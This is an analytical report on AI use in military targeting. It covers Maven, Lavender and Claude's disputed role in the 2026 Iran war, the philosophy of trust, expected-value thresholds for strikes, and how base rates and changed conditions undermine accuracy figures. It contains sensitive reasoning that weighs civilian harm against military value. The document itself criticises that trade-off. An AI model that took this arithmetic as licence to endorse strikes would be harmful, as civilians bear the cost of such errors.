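# Trust, Verification and Oversight of AI in Military Targeting

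## How AI is used to choose military targets

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapon and for what purpose. Computers have helped with this for decades. Older programs, such as those that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Since about 2017, armed forces have been adding artificial intelligence (AI), software that extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data, often in ways that people find hard to trace. The United States used AI in its 2026 air campaign against Iran to help find, rank and prepare targets for officers to approve.

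When one of these systems recommends a target, the commander generally can't redo the analysis, because the software is meant to process more material than a staff could read. The commander therefore needs some other justification for acting on the recommendation, such as the system's record in tests or a separate check on that target. How strongly this evidence supports acting depends on what the software did and at which step of the targeting process.

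Most AI used in targeting today is decision-support software, which analyses information and recommends or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines these systems by six functions. The systems take in data of all kinds, generate information suited to each user's role, let users build their own displays and reports, automate some of the steps in carrying out a decision, share one body of knowledge among many people, and connect directly to existing military systems.

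Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, though the distinction is less clear in practice. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the international debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected decision support, which may have more influence on how wars are fought. They also caution that calling the software "support" implies that it helps, when it may instead weaken the human role.

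Officials often describe decision support as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before any use of force. The term does not specify how much that person must know or how long they must have to think. US policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

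### One target from database to damage assessment

Work on a fixed target, such as a radar station that the United States expects to attack early in a war, can begin decades before any strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report from March 2026, describes the first steps. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations and gives each one a "basic encyclopedia" number. One agency is then responsible for keeping the information under that number current.

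Software can help update information about a target site by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports, and image-recognition tools can compare pictures from different dates to find changes. However, this may not happen routinely for fixed targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers normally look first and pass an image on for computer comparison if they notice an anomaly. Albergotti adds that the military has designed most of its AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less of it to re-examine sites already on a list.

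As war approaches, analysts check that a site is a legitimate target and is not on the "no strike" list, which covers buildings such as schools. Planners also have to decide what to hit first, and software can supply precise coordinates and an order of priority. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the American system for a particular type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have it rank them by strategic importance.

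A specialist called a weaponeer then matches the radar station with a munition. At this stage the software can propose aircraft or other units for the strike and compare them by distance, fuel and time to reach the target. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the software also recommends specific weapons based on how many are in stock and how they have performed before.

Lawyers review the proposed strike and advise the commander. A language model can scan and summarise the documents in the file, or draft an analysis from documents that a user uploads. A three-star officer (a lieutenant general or vice admiral) usually gives approval, but sensitive targets go to a higher authority. Reviewers look at the target again in the last day or two before the attack.

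Once a target is approved, it must be turned into an order for a particular unit. The standard American planning cycle for aircraft takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that automating data handling and the writing of formatted orders could shorten it. After the strike, drones and satellites collect images of the site, and analysts assess the damage with the help of AI tools. If a target such as a radar still works, it can go back on the target list. According to Klare, the American system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

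This sequence is the targeting cycle, which soldiers often call the kill chain. Each step relies on the ones before it, so if a database entry is out of date, the ranking, the choice of weapon and the legal review can all be wrong too. This seems to have happened with the girls' school in Minab that a missile hit on the first day of the Iran war.

### Image recognition, data fusion and language models

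Reports that "AI picked the targets" usually run together three kinds of software, which do different jobs and fail in different ways.

Image recognition, or computer vision, finds and labels objects in pictures and video. Developers train a model on many example images until it can mark, say, a vehicle in a live drone feed. The military wanted this because it had far more footage than its people could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of images from Maxar's commercial satellites.

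Such models can lose accuracy when conditions change. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) recounts that American soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and had its developers improve it. A model can also detect a vehicle correctly without establishing whether the people inside are fighters. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which image recognition picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected this claim.

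A data-fusion platform combines information from many sources, typically on a map. Much of the platform is database and display software, with AI models feeding into it. CENTCOM's platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's programme, said that analysts had previously spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A platform can work as designed and still show the wrong thing if a record behind the map is wrong. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI efforts, has said the biggest challenge is supplying current and accurate data.

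Large language models, the newest addition, learn from large and varied collections of text and can be questioned in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for the programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition models. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop options. Their best-known fault is producing fluent but false statements, which matters a good deal if an officer reads a model's summary and not the documents it summarises.

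The three kinds of system often work in sequence. An image model may label an object, the platform may place it beside an old intelligence report, and a language model may then summarise both. An officer can learn little from a test of one component about how reliable the others are.

### Maven, Gospel, Lavender and Delta

The main American system, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over. Palantir's platform now covers most of the targeting cycle, from detecting targets to choosing weapons and assessing damage. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March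 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal, long-term programme.

Israel has used two AI systems to suggest targets in Gaza. Gospel reportedly proposes buildings, while Lavender lists people as suspected militants. Lavender's list included 37,000 people at one point, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Analysts send the suggestions up the chain of command for confirmation, but there is dispute over how closely anyone checked Lavender's.

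Ukraine's Delta gives its forces a shared digital map of the battlefield. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with Gospel and Lavender as software that gathers intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets, though they stress that the countries' systems differ substantially. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* explains the wider policy behind such investment. Better weapons alone are not enough, it argues, because modern war requires very fast decisions on growing volumes of information.

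### How large the use has become

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practise the steps from finding a possible target to firing at it, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. The first test with Maven, in 2020, did not go especially well. Within a few years, Probasco reports, a cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US history. Advocates cite this exercise result more often than any other figure.

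That large saving in labour came from an exercise, which does not show how often such a small cell would choose wrongly in a real war. The Army's leaders want to go further, and hope that units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 divided the work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

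The pace of actual strikes in the Iran war was far below 1,000 an hour, though still high by past standards. The United States and Israel began the war on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign, Operation Epic Fury. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

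These numbers show how many targets American forces hit, not how many AI found. Many locations came from Israeli intelligence, and the United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Washington Post's sources said Maven suggested hundreds of targets during the planning. For the rest, Maven may mainly have helped to organise and rank targets, or to get orders to units sooner. No public source breaks down the total by Maven's role.

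### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role

Since late 2024, Maven's users have had access to Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Reports conflict on how much Claude itself was involved in suggesting targets in Iran.

Defense One gives the narrowest account of Claude's role. Citing The Economist journalist Shashank Joshi, it describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other modules and simplifies the operator's work, but does not directly recommend targets. Albergotti similarly writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven suggests targets. Klare goes further, writing that Maven and Claude together can generate target lists and rank them. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle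 scenarios".

Some of this disagreement may be about words. If Claude summarises the reports that lead an analyst to nominate a site, one writer could fairly call that document work and another target identification. But the accounts can't all be right about whether Claude took part in producing the lists, and the people who would know have not settled it. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (The Next Web, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the company's models, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". The question is now partly historical, because the Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic as a supplier during a dispute over limits on Claude's use. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer as saying in October that the replacement had already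 happened, with no operational impact.

### The case for using these systems

The main reason military users give for using AI is speed. Cooper said in March that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, so that commanders can decide faster than the enemy can react. US officials say the rapid selection of new targets in Iran kept damaged forces from rebuilding. A related reason is the volume of data. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever looked at the footage. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

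Some supporters also expect AI to reduce mistakes. Staffs without modern AI have made terrible ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and chances for error, since people must repeatedly collect data, seek permission and match munitions by hand. Albergotti argues that a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school in Minab. It seems plausible that AI could have found the school this way, but Maven was in service that day.

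There is much better evidence that AI speeds up targeting than that it reduces errors. CSIS states that Maven can accelerate decisions without loss of rigour because users can quickly and easily validate the AI's labels, but it offers no error rates from combat. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, with no sign that the technology had reduced it. This doesn't show that the AI caused the increase, because the government keeps secret how many strikes its algorithms aided, and other things about the campaign may also have changed. But the finding counts against any confident claim that the technology has already made strikes safer for civilians.

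A faster cycle does not guarantee a better choice of targets. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Shanahan has asked. By July 2026 Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. In the same article Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster.

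## What it means to trust a targeting system

Military leaders often say that AI will be of no use in war unless soldiers trust it. Trust can mean that an officer feels confident in a system, that the officer acts on its output, or that the system deserves the officer's confidence. An officer who is short of time may act on a recommendation while doubting it, and another may feel sure of software that is often wrong. Here trust means confidence in a system, and reliance means acting on its output without fully checking it. A system is trustworthy for a task if it is reliable enough to justify that reliance.

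### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers think that trust involves more than confidence. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting people means depending on their good will, whereas we can rely on their habits or fears without assuming any good will. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

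Targeting software, like Kant's routine, seems to be something people can rely on but not trust. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) sets out five conditions for trusting another party to do something. The truster must be confident that the other party will do it, believe them competent, be vulnerable if they fail, be open to betrayal, and expect them to act from good will or a sense of obligation. Ryan argues that AI can meet only the first three, because it doesn't care about the people who depend on it and nobody can hold it morally responsible. On this view, people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Bryson's *AI & Global Governance* (2018) adds that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that we know how likely it is to do its assigned task and so that the people behind it answer for any damage.

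Researchers who study how people use machines define trust more loosely. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and the agent can be a machine. Ryan's view allows for an officer to trust Maven in this sense, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. But Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. That is a good reason to choose the word carefully, but the attitude still matters because it affects what people do. Bryson's claim that we can know how likely a system is to succeed is harder to accept in war, where conditions may differ from those of any test.

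### What the commander is relying on

Baier treats trust as a three-part relation in which one party trusts another with something valuable. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive, because the decision goes beyond what the parents entrusted. It is also useful to ask what is being entrusted in targeting, since "trusting the AI" can mean relying on several different things.

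Trusting a targeting system involves trusting the model, the data behind it, and the operator who reads the output. The model and the data can fail separately, and a commander often sees only what the operator passes on.

The supplier is different, because it consists of people who make promises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trust, unlike reliance, requires a commitment from the other side. If a colleague always brings too much lunch to work, you can rely on the leftovers, but you have no grounds to feel betrayed if one day there are none. A software company has signed a contract and made statements about its product, so an armed force can trust it in the full sense and the company can betray that trust. Ryan similarly says that eBay's users rely on its website but trust the company.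 The company's trustworthiness and the model's reliability don't guarantee each other, and an honest company can sell an inaccurate model. Trust in the supplier probably matters most for things the customer can't easily test, such as what changed in the latest update.

The commander usually depends on the whole chain, which can be less reliable than any of its parts. Suppose the model, the data, a language model's summary and the operator's reading of it are each right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them later, all four are right only about 92% of the time.

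### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

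Lee and See also want trust to have resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when the system's capability does. An officer who feels about equally confident in labels from clear daylight images and from blurred night ones has poor resolution, even if that confidence is right for the system overall. Trust should also be specific to a particular function at a particular time. The American soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed had this kind of trust.

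Trust in a targeting system can rest on its performance, how it works, or the purpose for which its designers built it. Trust doesn't fully determine reliance, since people with a heavy workload or little time may use a system they doubt or skip one they trust.

### A threshold for striking

An officer with calibrated trust in a targeting system can judge how likely its recommendations are to be right. The likelihood needed to act on one depends on what is at stake.

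Suppose a system recommends a building. Let p be the probability that the building is a valid target, B the value of striking it if it is valid, and H the harm of striking it if it isn't. If holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of a strike is pB − (1 − p)H. This is positive only if

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm of a wrong strike equals the benefit of a right one, p, the probability that the strike is right, must be above 0.5. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, p must be above 0.95, and if it is 99 times the benefit, p must be above 0.99.

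The calculation leaves a lot to judgment. B should already account for the bystanders whom a strike on a valid target may kill. p is the share of such recommendations that are valid. If valid targets are rare, p can be far lower than the share of all objects that the system labels correctly. Near the threshold, a small error in p can also turn an expected gain into an expected loss. With H at 19B, a commander who estimates p at 0.96 expects a strike to gain 0.2B, but if the true figure is 0.90, the strike has an expected loss of 1.0B.

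### When another check is worth its cost

A commander can often check a target further before deciding whether to strike, for example by asking for a new satellite image or a second analyst's review. Suppose a check rejects 80% of wrong targets but also 5% of valid ones, and H is still 19B. At p = 0.97, striking without the check is worth 0.97B − 0.03 × 19B, or 0.40B. With the check, the commander strikes 95% of the valid targets and 20% of the wrong ones, which is worth about 0.81B. The check is therefore worth up to 0.41B, even though the target had already passed the threshold.

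| Probability that the target is valid | Best value without the check | Best value with the check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 (hold fire) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (hold fire) | 0.48B | 0.48B |
| 0.95 | 0 (either) | 0.71B | 0.71B |
| 0.97 | 0.40B (strike) | 0.81B | 0.41B |
| 0.999 | 0.98B (strike) | 0.98B | 0 |

The check has no value when its result could not change the decision. If a target is 70% likely to be valid before the check, passing raises that to only about 92%, so the commander should hold fire either way. If the target is 99.9% likely to be valid, failing lowers that only to 98%, which is still high enough to fire. The check has some value when the initial probability is between about 80% and 99.7%, and it has the most when that probability is at the threshold for firing.

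Let d be the share of wrong targets that a check catches, r the share of valid targets that it rejects, and c its cost. If the commander would otherwise strike, the check is worth doing when (1 − p)dH − prB > c. If the commander would otherwise hold fire, it is worth doing when p(1 − r)B − (1 − p)(1 − d)H > c.

The main drawback of checking a target is the time it takes. A day's delay may make almost no difference for a fixed radar station, but a mobile missile launcher could be gone in an hour. The benefit depends heavily on whether the check is independent. A second analyst who consults the same outdated database entry will tend to repeat the first one's mistake, so d is close to zero for the errors that matter.

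Some philosophers would say that a commander who keeps checking a targeting system has stopped trusting it. The philosophical paper *The Problem of Trust* gives accepting a mechanic's quote without asking for a second one as an example of trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. This could matter between colleagues, who may resent being second-guessed. Software doesn't resent being checked, so there is little reason to skip a worthwhile check on it.

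### Whether civilian deaths can have a price

One objection is that no commander may trade civilian lives for military value in this way. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target, regardless of how the expected gains and losses compare. Commanders do have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but that rule applies to bystanders near a military target. It doesn't permit an attack on a building that may well be a school.

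The formula has no such limit. If B is three times H, the threshold falls to 0.25, and a strike can have positive expected value even when the target is probably civilian. The arithmetic also leaves out the moral objection that the people in a wrongly chosen house never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the value of the other strikes.

The usual reply is that any armed force that carries out strikes tolerates some errors, and so weighs the harm of a wrong strike against the benefit of a right one, whether or not it admits this. A commander who will strike when the probability that a target is valid is 0.90, but no lower, is acting as if a wrong strike were nine times as bad as a right one is good. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Any such level implies a ratio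 of this kind. Officers sometimes state which errors they would accept. In a survey by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), one officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems without an accountable human. If that means that 95% of the chosen targets are valid, the implied ratio is 19 to 1. Another would accept civilian casualties if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers".

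This reply shows that the trade-off exists even if no one names a number, but not that every trade-off is acceptable. A speed limit also implies that a society tolerates some road deaths, but nobody concludes that a driver may run someone over if the trip is urgent enough. The threshold is probably best used as a minimum. A strike below it is expected to do more harm than good, and a strike that meets it must still satisfy the law's separate requirements. A target's high value also shouldn't lower the standard of proof that it is a target.

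### Opaque systems, uneven systems and human analysts

Suppose that a model looks for missile launchers, 97% of its recommendations are correct, and nobody knows how it finds them. By the formula alone, the missing explanation doesn't matter. Bryson points out that we hold human institutions to account even though human brains are far more inscrutable than anything engineers have built. But the reasons behind a good record affect how long it will last. If the model is actually detecting a type of camouflage netting, its accuracy could collapse when farmers start buying the same netting. Someone who understood the model could foresee this, whereas someone with only the record would find out from strikes on the wrong targets. An unexplained record is therefore decent evidence of how the system will perform in conditions like those the record covers, and much weaker evidence of how it will perform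 in new ones.

An average can also hide a local failure. Imagine 1,000 recommendations, of which 970 are valid. Forty of the 1,000 concern one village, and only 20 of those are valid, perhaps because local farm buildings resemble weapons stores. The overall rate of 97% is above a threshold of 95%, but the rate in the village is 50%. If the harm of striking an invalid target (H) is 19 times the benefit of striking a valid one (B), striking all 1,000 is worth 400B, while leaving out the village raises the total to 760B. In Lee and See's terms, an officer who trusts the system equally everywhere has trust that is calibrated on average but lacks specificity.

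The difficulty is that nobody may know about the village beforehand. Dividing a record ever more finely by district, season or type of building eventually leaves only a few cases in each group, and five correct recommendations are weak evidence that the sixth will be correct. Extra checks make sense where there is some reason to expect a difference, such as unfamiliar buildings or a dialect that the language software handles badly.

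A human analyst who was right equally often, in the same places, would give the commander the same p. A commander who rejected the software for its error rate but accepted the analyst would then be inconsistent. Bailey (2023), in *Why humans can't trust AI*, still sees a difference, because people share a common experience that makes them largely predictable to one another. That seems partly right, since a commander may know that a tired analyst gets careless, and can ask how sure the analyst is. But people are often wrong about their own reasoning, and familiarity can make a poor analyst seem better than their record.

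Scale is a stronger reason to treat analysts and software differently, because a flaw in widely used software can affect every unit at once, while an analyst's blind spot affects that analyst's cases. The two also differ in responsibility. On the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Lushenko and Adam Henschke, the philosopher Robert Sparrow observes that computers won't feel regret or stand trial for war crimes. These differences bear on how many targets a force should let one source recommend and who must answer for them, though they don't change the odds that a single recommendation is right.

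### What officers and cadets say about trust

The best-known evidence on military attitudes comes from Lushenko's survey experiment in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, reports usable responses from nearly 100 officers, for more than 800 observations. The officers were a convenience sample, so they don't represent the US military as a whole.

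The survey used a conjoint design, in which a researcher varies many features at once to see how much each one matters. Officers read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko randomly varied the technology's platform, purpose, precision, autonomy and contribution to the mission, the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, how the technology was regulated, and which other countries had it. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

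Civilian deaths affected trust most. The highest toll lowered it by 0.31 compared with a toll of 0–2. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Neither the platform nor adoption by China or Russia made a clear difference. The size of these effects depends partly on the ranges Lushenko chose, so the results don't prove that officers generally care three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision.

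Average trust was 0.70 at maximum precision and still 0.47 at the highest civilian toll, just below the middle of the scale. Some officers held views that no level of performance could change. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one wrote, while accepting that AI would be a big part of the future.

These results are limited evidence about trust in targeting software. The scenarios described a fictional technology, often a weapon or a communications relay, rather than a system that recommends targets to a commander. Officers also read the number of deaths before rating their trust, but a commander can't know that number when deciding whether to strike.

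In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students as officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission, though the Modern War Institute article doesn't give the size of the difference. In the threshold formula, this means they accepted a lower p when B was higher, which is the trade-off the formula's critics object to.

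Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, question the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Lushenko cites the study as further evidence that people in the military don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. On the podcast, though, he says training could lead cadets to accept "minotaur" warfare, in which AI directs human troops. Henschke responds that we can't judge whether the technology deserves trust from the attitudes of personnel, old or young.

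People can also approve of using AI more than they trust it. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and Lushenko, 2023) proposed that Americans may be more willing to use AI than their trust in it would suggest. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warned of the same pattern among officers, which Lushenko attributed on the podcast to a military culture that presents AI as essential for keeping ahead of adversaries. An officer's stated trust is thus a poor predictor of how that officer will respond to a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets and comparable members of the public reported similar trust in AI, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

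## Testing whether the system identifies targets correctly

An officer can match trust to a system's accuracy only if someone has measured that accuracy. Accuracy can mean several different quantities, and a system can score well on one and badly on another. This section covers tests of whether the things the software marks as military targets really are military targets, which are different from the tests needed to find out a model's goals.

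### Error rates and base rates

When an AI system flags buildings in a city as military, testers who know which ones are military can calculate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of military buildings that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of civilian buildings that it flags. A commander looking at a flagged building needs a third figure, the share of flagged buildings that are military. This is the p in the threshold formula for striking.

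If the city has 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are military, and the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, it will flag 180 military buildings and miss 20. It will also flag 2% of the 9,800 civilian buildings, which is 196. Only 180 of the 376 flagged buildings, or 48%, are military. A commander who needs p to be above 0.95 could not strike any of them based on the flag alone.

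The result is so poor because civilian buildings outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. The share of military buildings among all those examined is called the base rate. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

p = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The same software therefore gives very different results in different places:

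| Military buildings among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

A developer who tests the software on a set of pictures that is half military could truthfully report that 98% of its flags were valid, even though fewer than half would be valid in the city. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The system classifies about 97.8% of the city's buildings correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. An error rate, such as the roughly 10% reported for Israel's Lavender, is hard to interpret until we know which of these shares it describes.

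Base rates also help explain why some officials would accept less accurate software at sea. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of Project Maven, discusses this argument in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). If civilian ships have had time to leave a section of the Pacific, nearly everything still there is hostile, and an algorithm that can't tell one ship from another may be good enough, though this depends on the civilian ships having actually left.

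### When a second check helps

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks the 376 flagged buildings, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's. The reviewer keeps the flag on 162 of the 180 military buildings and about 4 of the 196 civilian ones, so about 98% of the remaining flags are correct. But the process now misses 38 of the city's 200 military buildings, up from 20.

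The improvement depends almost entirely on whether the second review is independent of the first. If all 196 false flags come from a database that still lists former army offices as military, and the second reviewer consults the same database, all 196 can pass again. The valid share then stays at about 48%, even though each file now has two approvals. Partial overlap also greatly reduces the improvement. If half of the false flags come from the shared records and the reviewer judges the other half independently, about 100 false flags remain with 162 correct ones, and only 62% are valid.

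The number of people who approved a target therefore matters less than whether they used different evidence, such as a new image or a public map. US doctrine includes a step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. But commanders may skip it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### Maven's published accuracy

Maven's first algorithms were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless in 2017 and disconnected it. It later gave them some help detecting people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

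The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure image recognition, such as whether the software could pick out a tank, and not how often the wider Maven Smart System ranks targets sensibly.

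They also don't show how many of Maven's flags were false. If the 60% is a sensitivity, the system would find 120 of the 200 military buildings in the invented city. With a false-positive rate of 2%, only 38% of its flags would be correct, but with a rate of 0.1%, 92% would be, even though it would still miss 80 military buildings.

The figures are more than two years old, and the models have probably improved a good deal since, but the newer public figures mostly measure speed. CSIS cites an unnamed official in Manson's book who said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

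An Air Force exercise called DASH-2 compared people with AI at planning strikes. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The organisers supplied the targets, so the exercise did not test whether AI could identify them.

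No comparable accuracy figure for the software used in Iran appears to be public. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, so outsiders can't easily obtain one. Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable, because the assurance that a human always decides is not enough. Nobody outside the programme currently seems able to say whether Maven identifies objects better than an analyst does.

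### Why Ukrainian drone makers keep an operator

Ukrainian companies have had several years to try automatic targeting against an enemy who hides. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, which makes semi-autonomous drones for the front line. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," he told Livingstone, because the rest are camouflaged. This is a problem of low sensitivity. Matviyuk requires an operator to command the final strike for a different reason, to keep civilians from being hit. Every Ukrainian drone company that Livingstone spoke to had the same rule.

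Matviyuk does not oppose autonomy in general, and the company is working on drones that rely less on their operators. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works in large offensives where the targets are not camouflaged. Livingstone suggests that Iran's fixed military sites may fit this description. If so, such software may perform better against a known air base than it has in Ukraine, though the Ukrainian experience is still a fair warning about hidden mobile launchers.

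American efforts to put target recognition on drones have also gone badly. Manson says that developers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, which the algorithms could sometimes do, but that this kind of recognition "has not been successful" on the drones themselves. Part of the trouble was fitting the software to many types of drone, and the algorithms arrived late.

A recognition score may cover only a small part of what can go wrong in a strike. In July 2026, Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and its software chose the target in the last part of the flight, according to the Ukrainian officials and experts cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed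 to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians. Even a perfect score at recognising propane tanks would not have shown that the drone could reach one safely, or that a tank at a petrol station was a lawful target.

### Why test results may not carry over to war

An error rate from a test applies to conditions like those in the test, and war tends to change those conditions, most obviously the terrain. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that algorithms that were right about 70% of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty ground.

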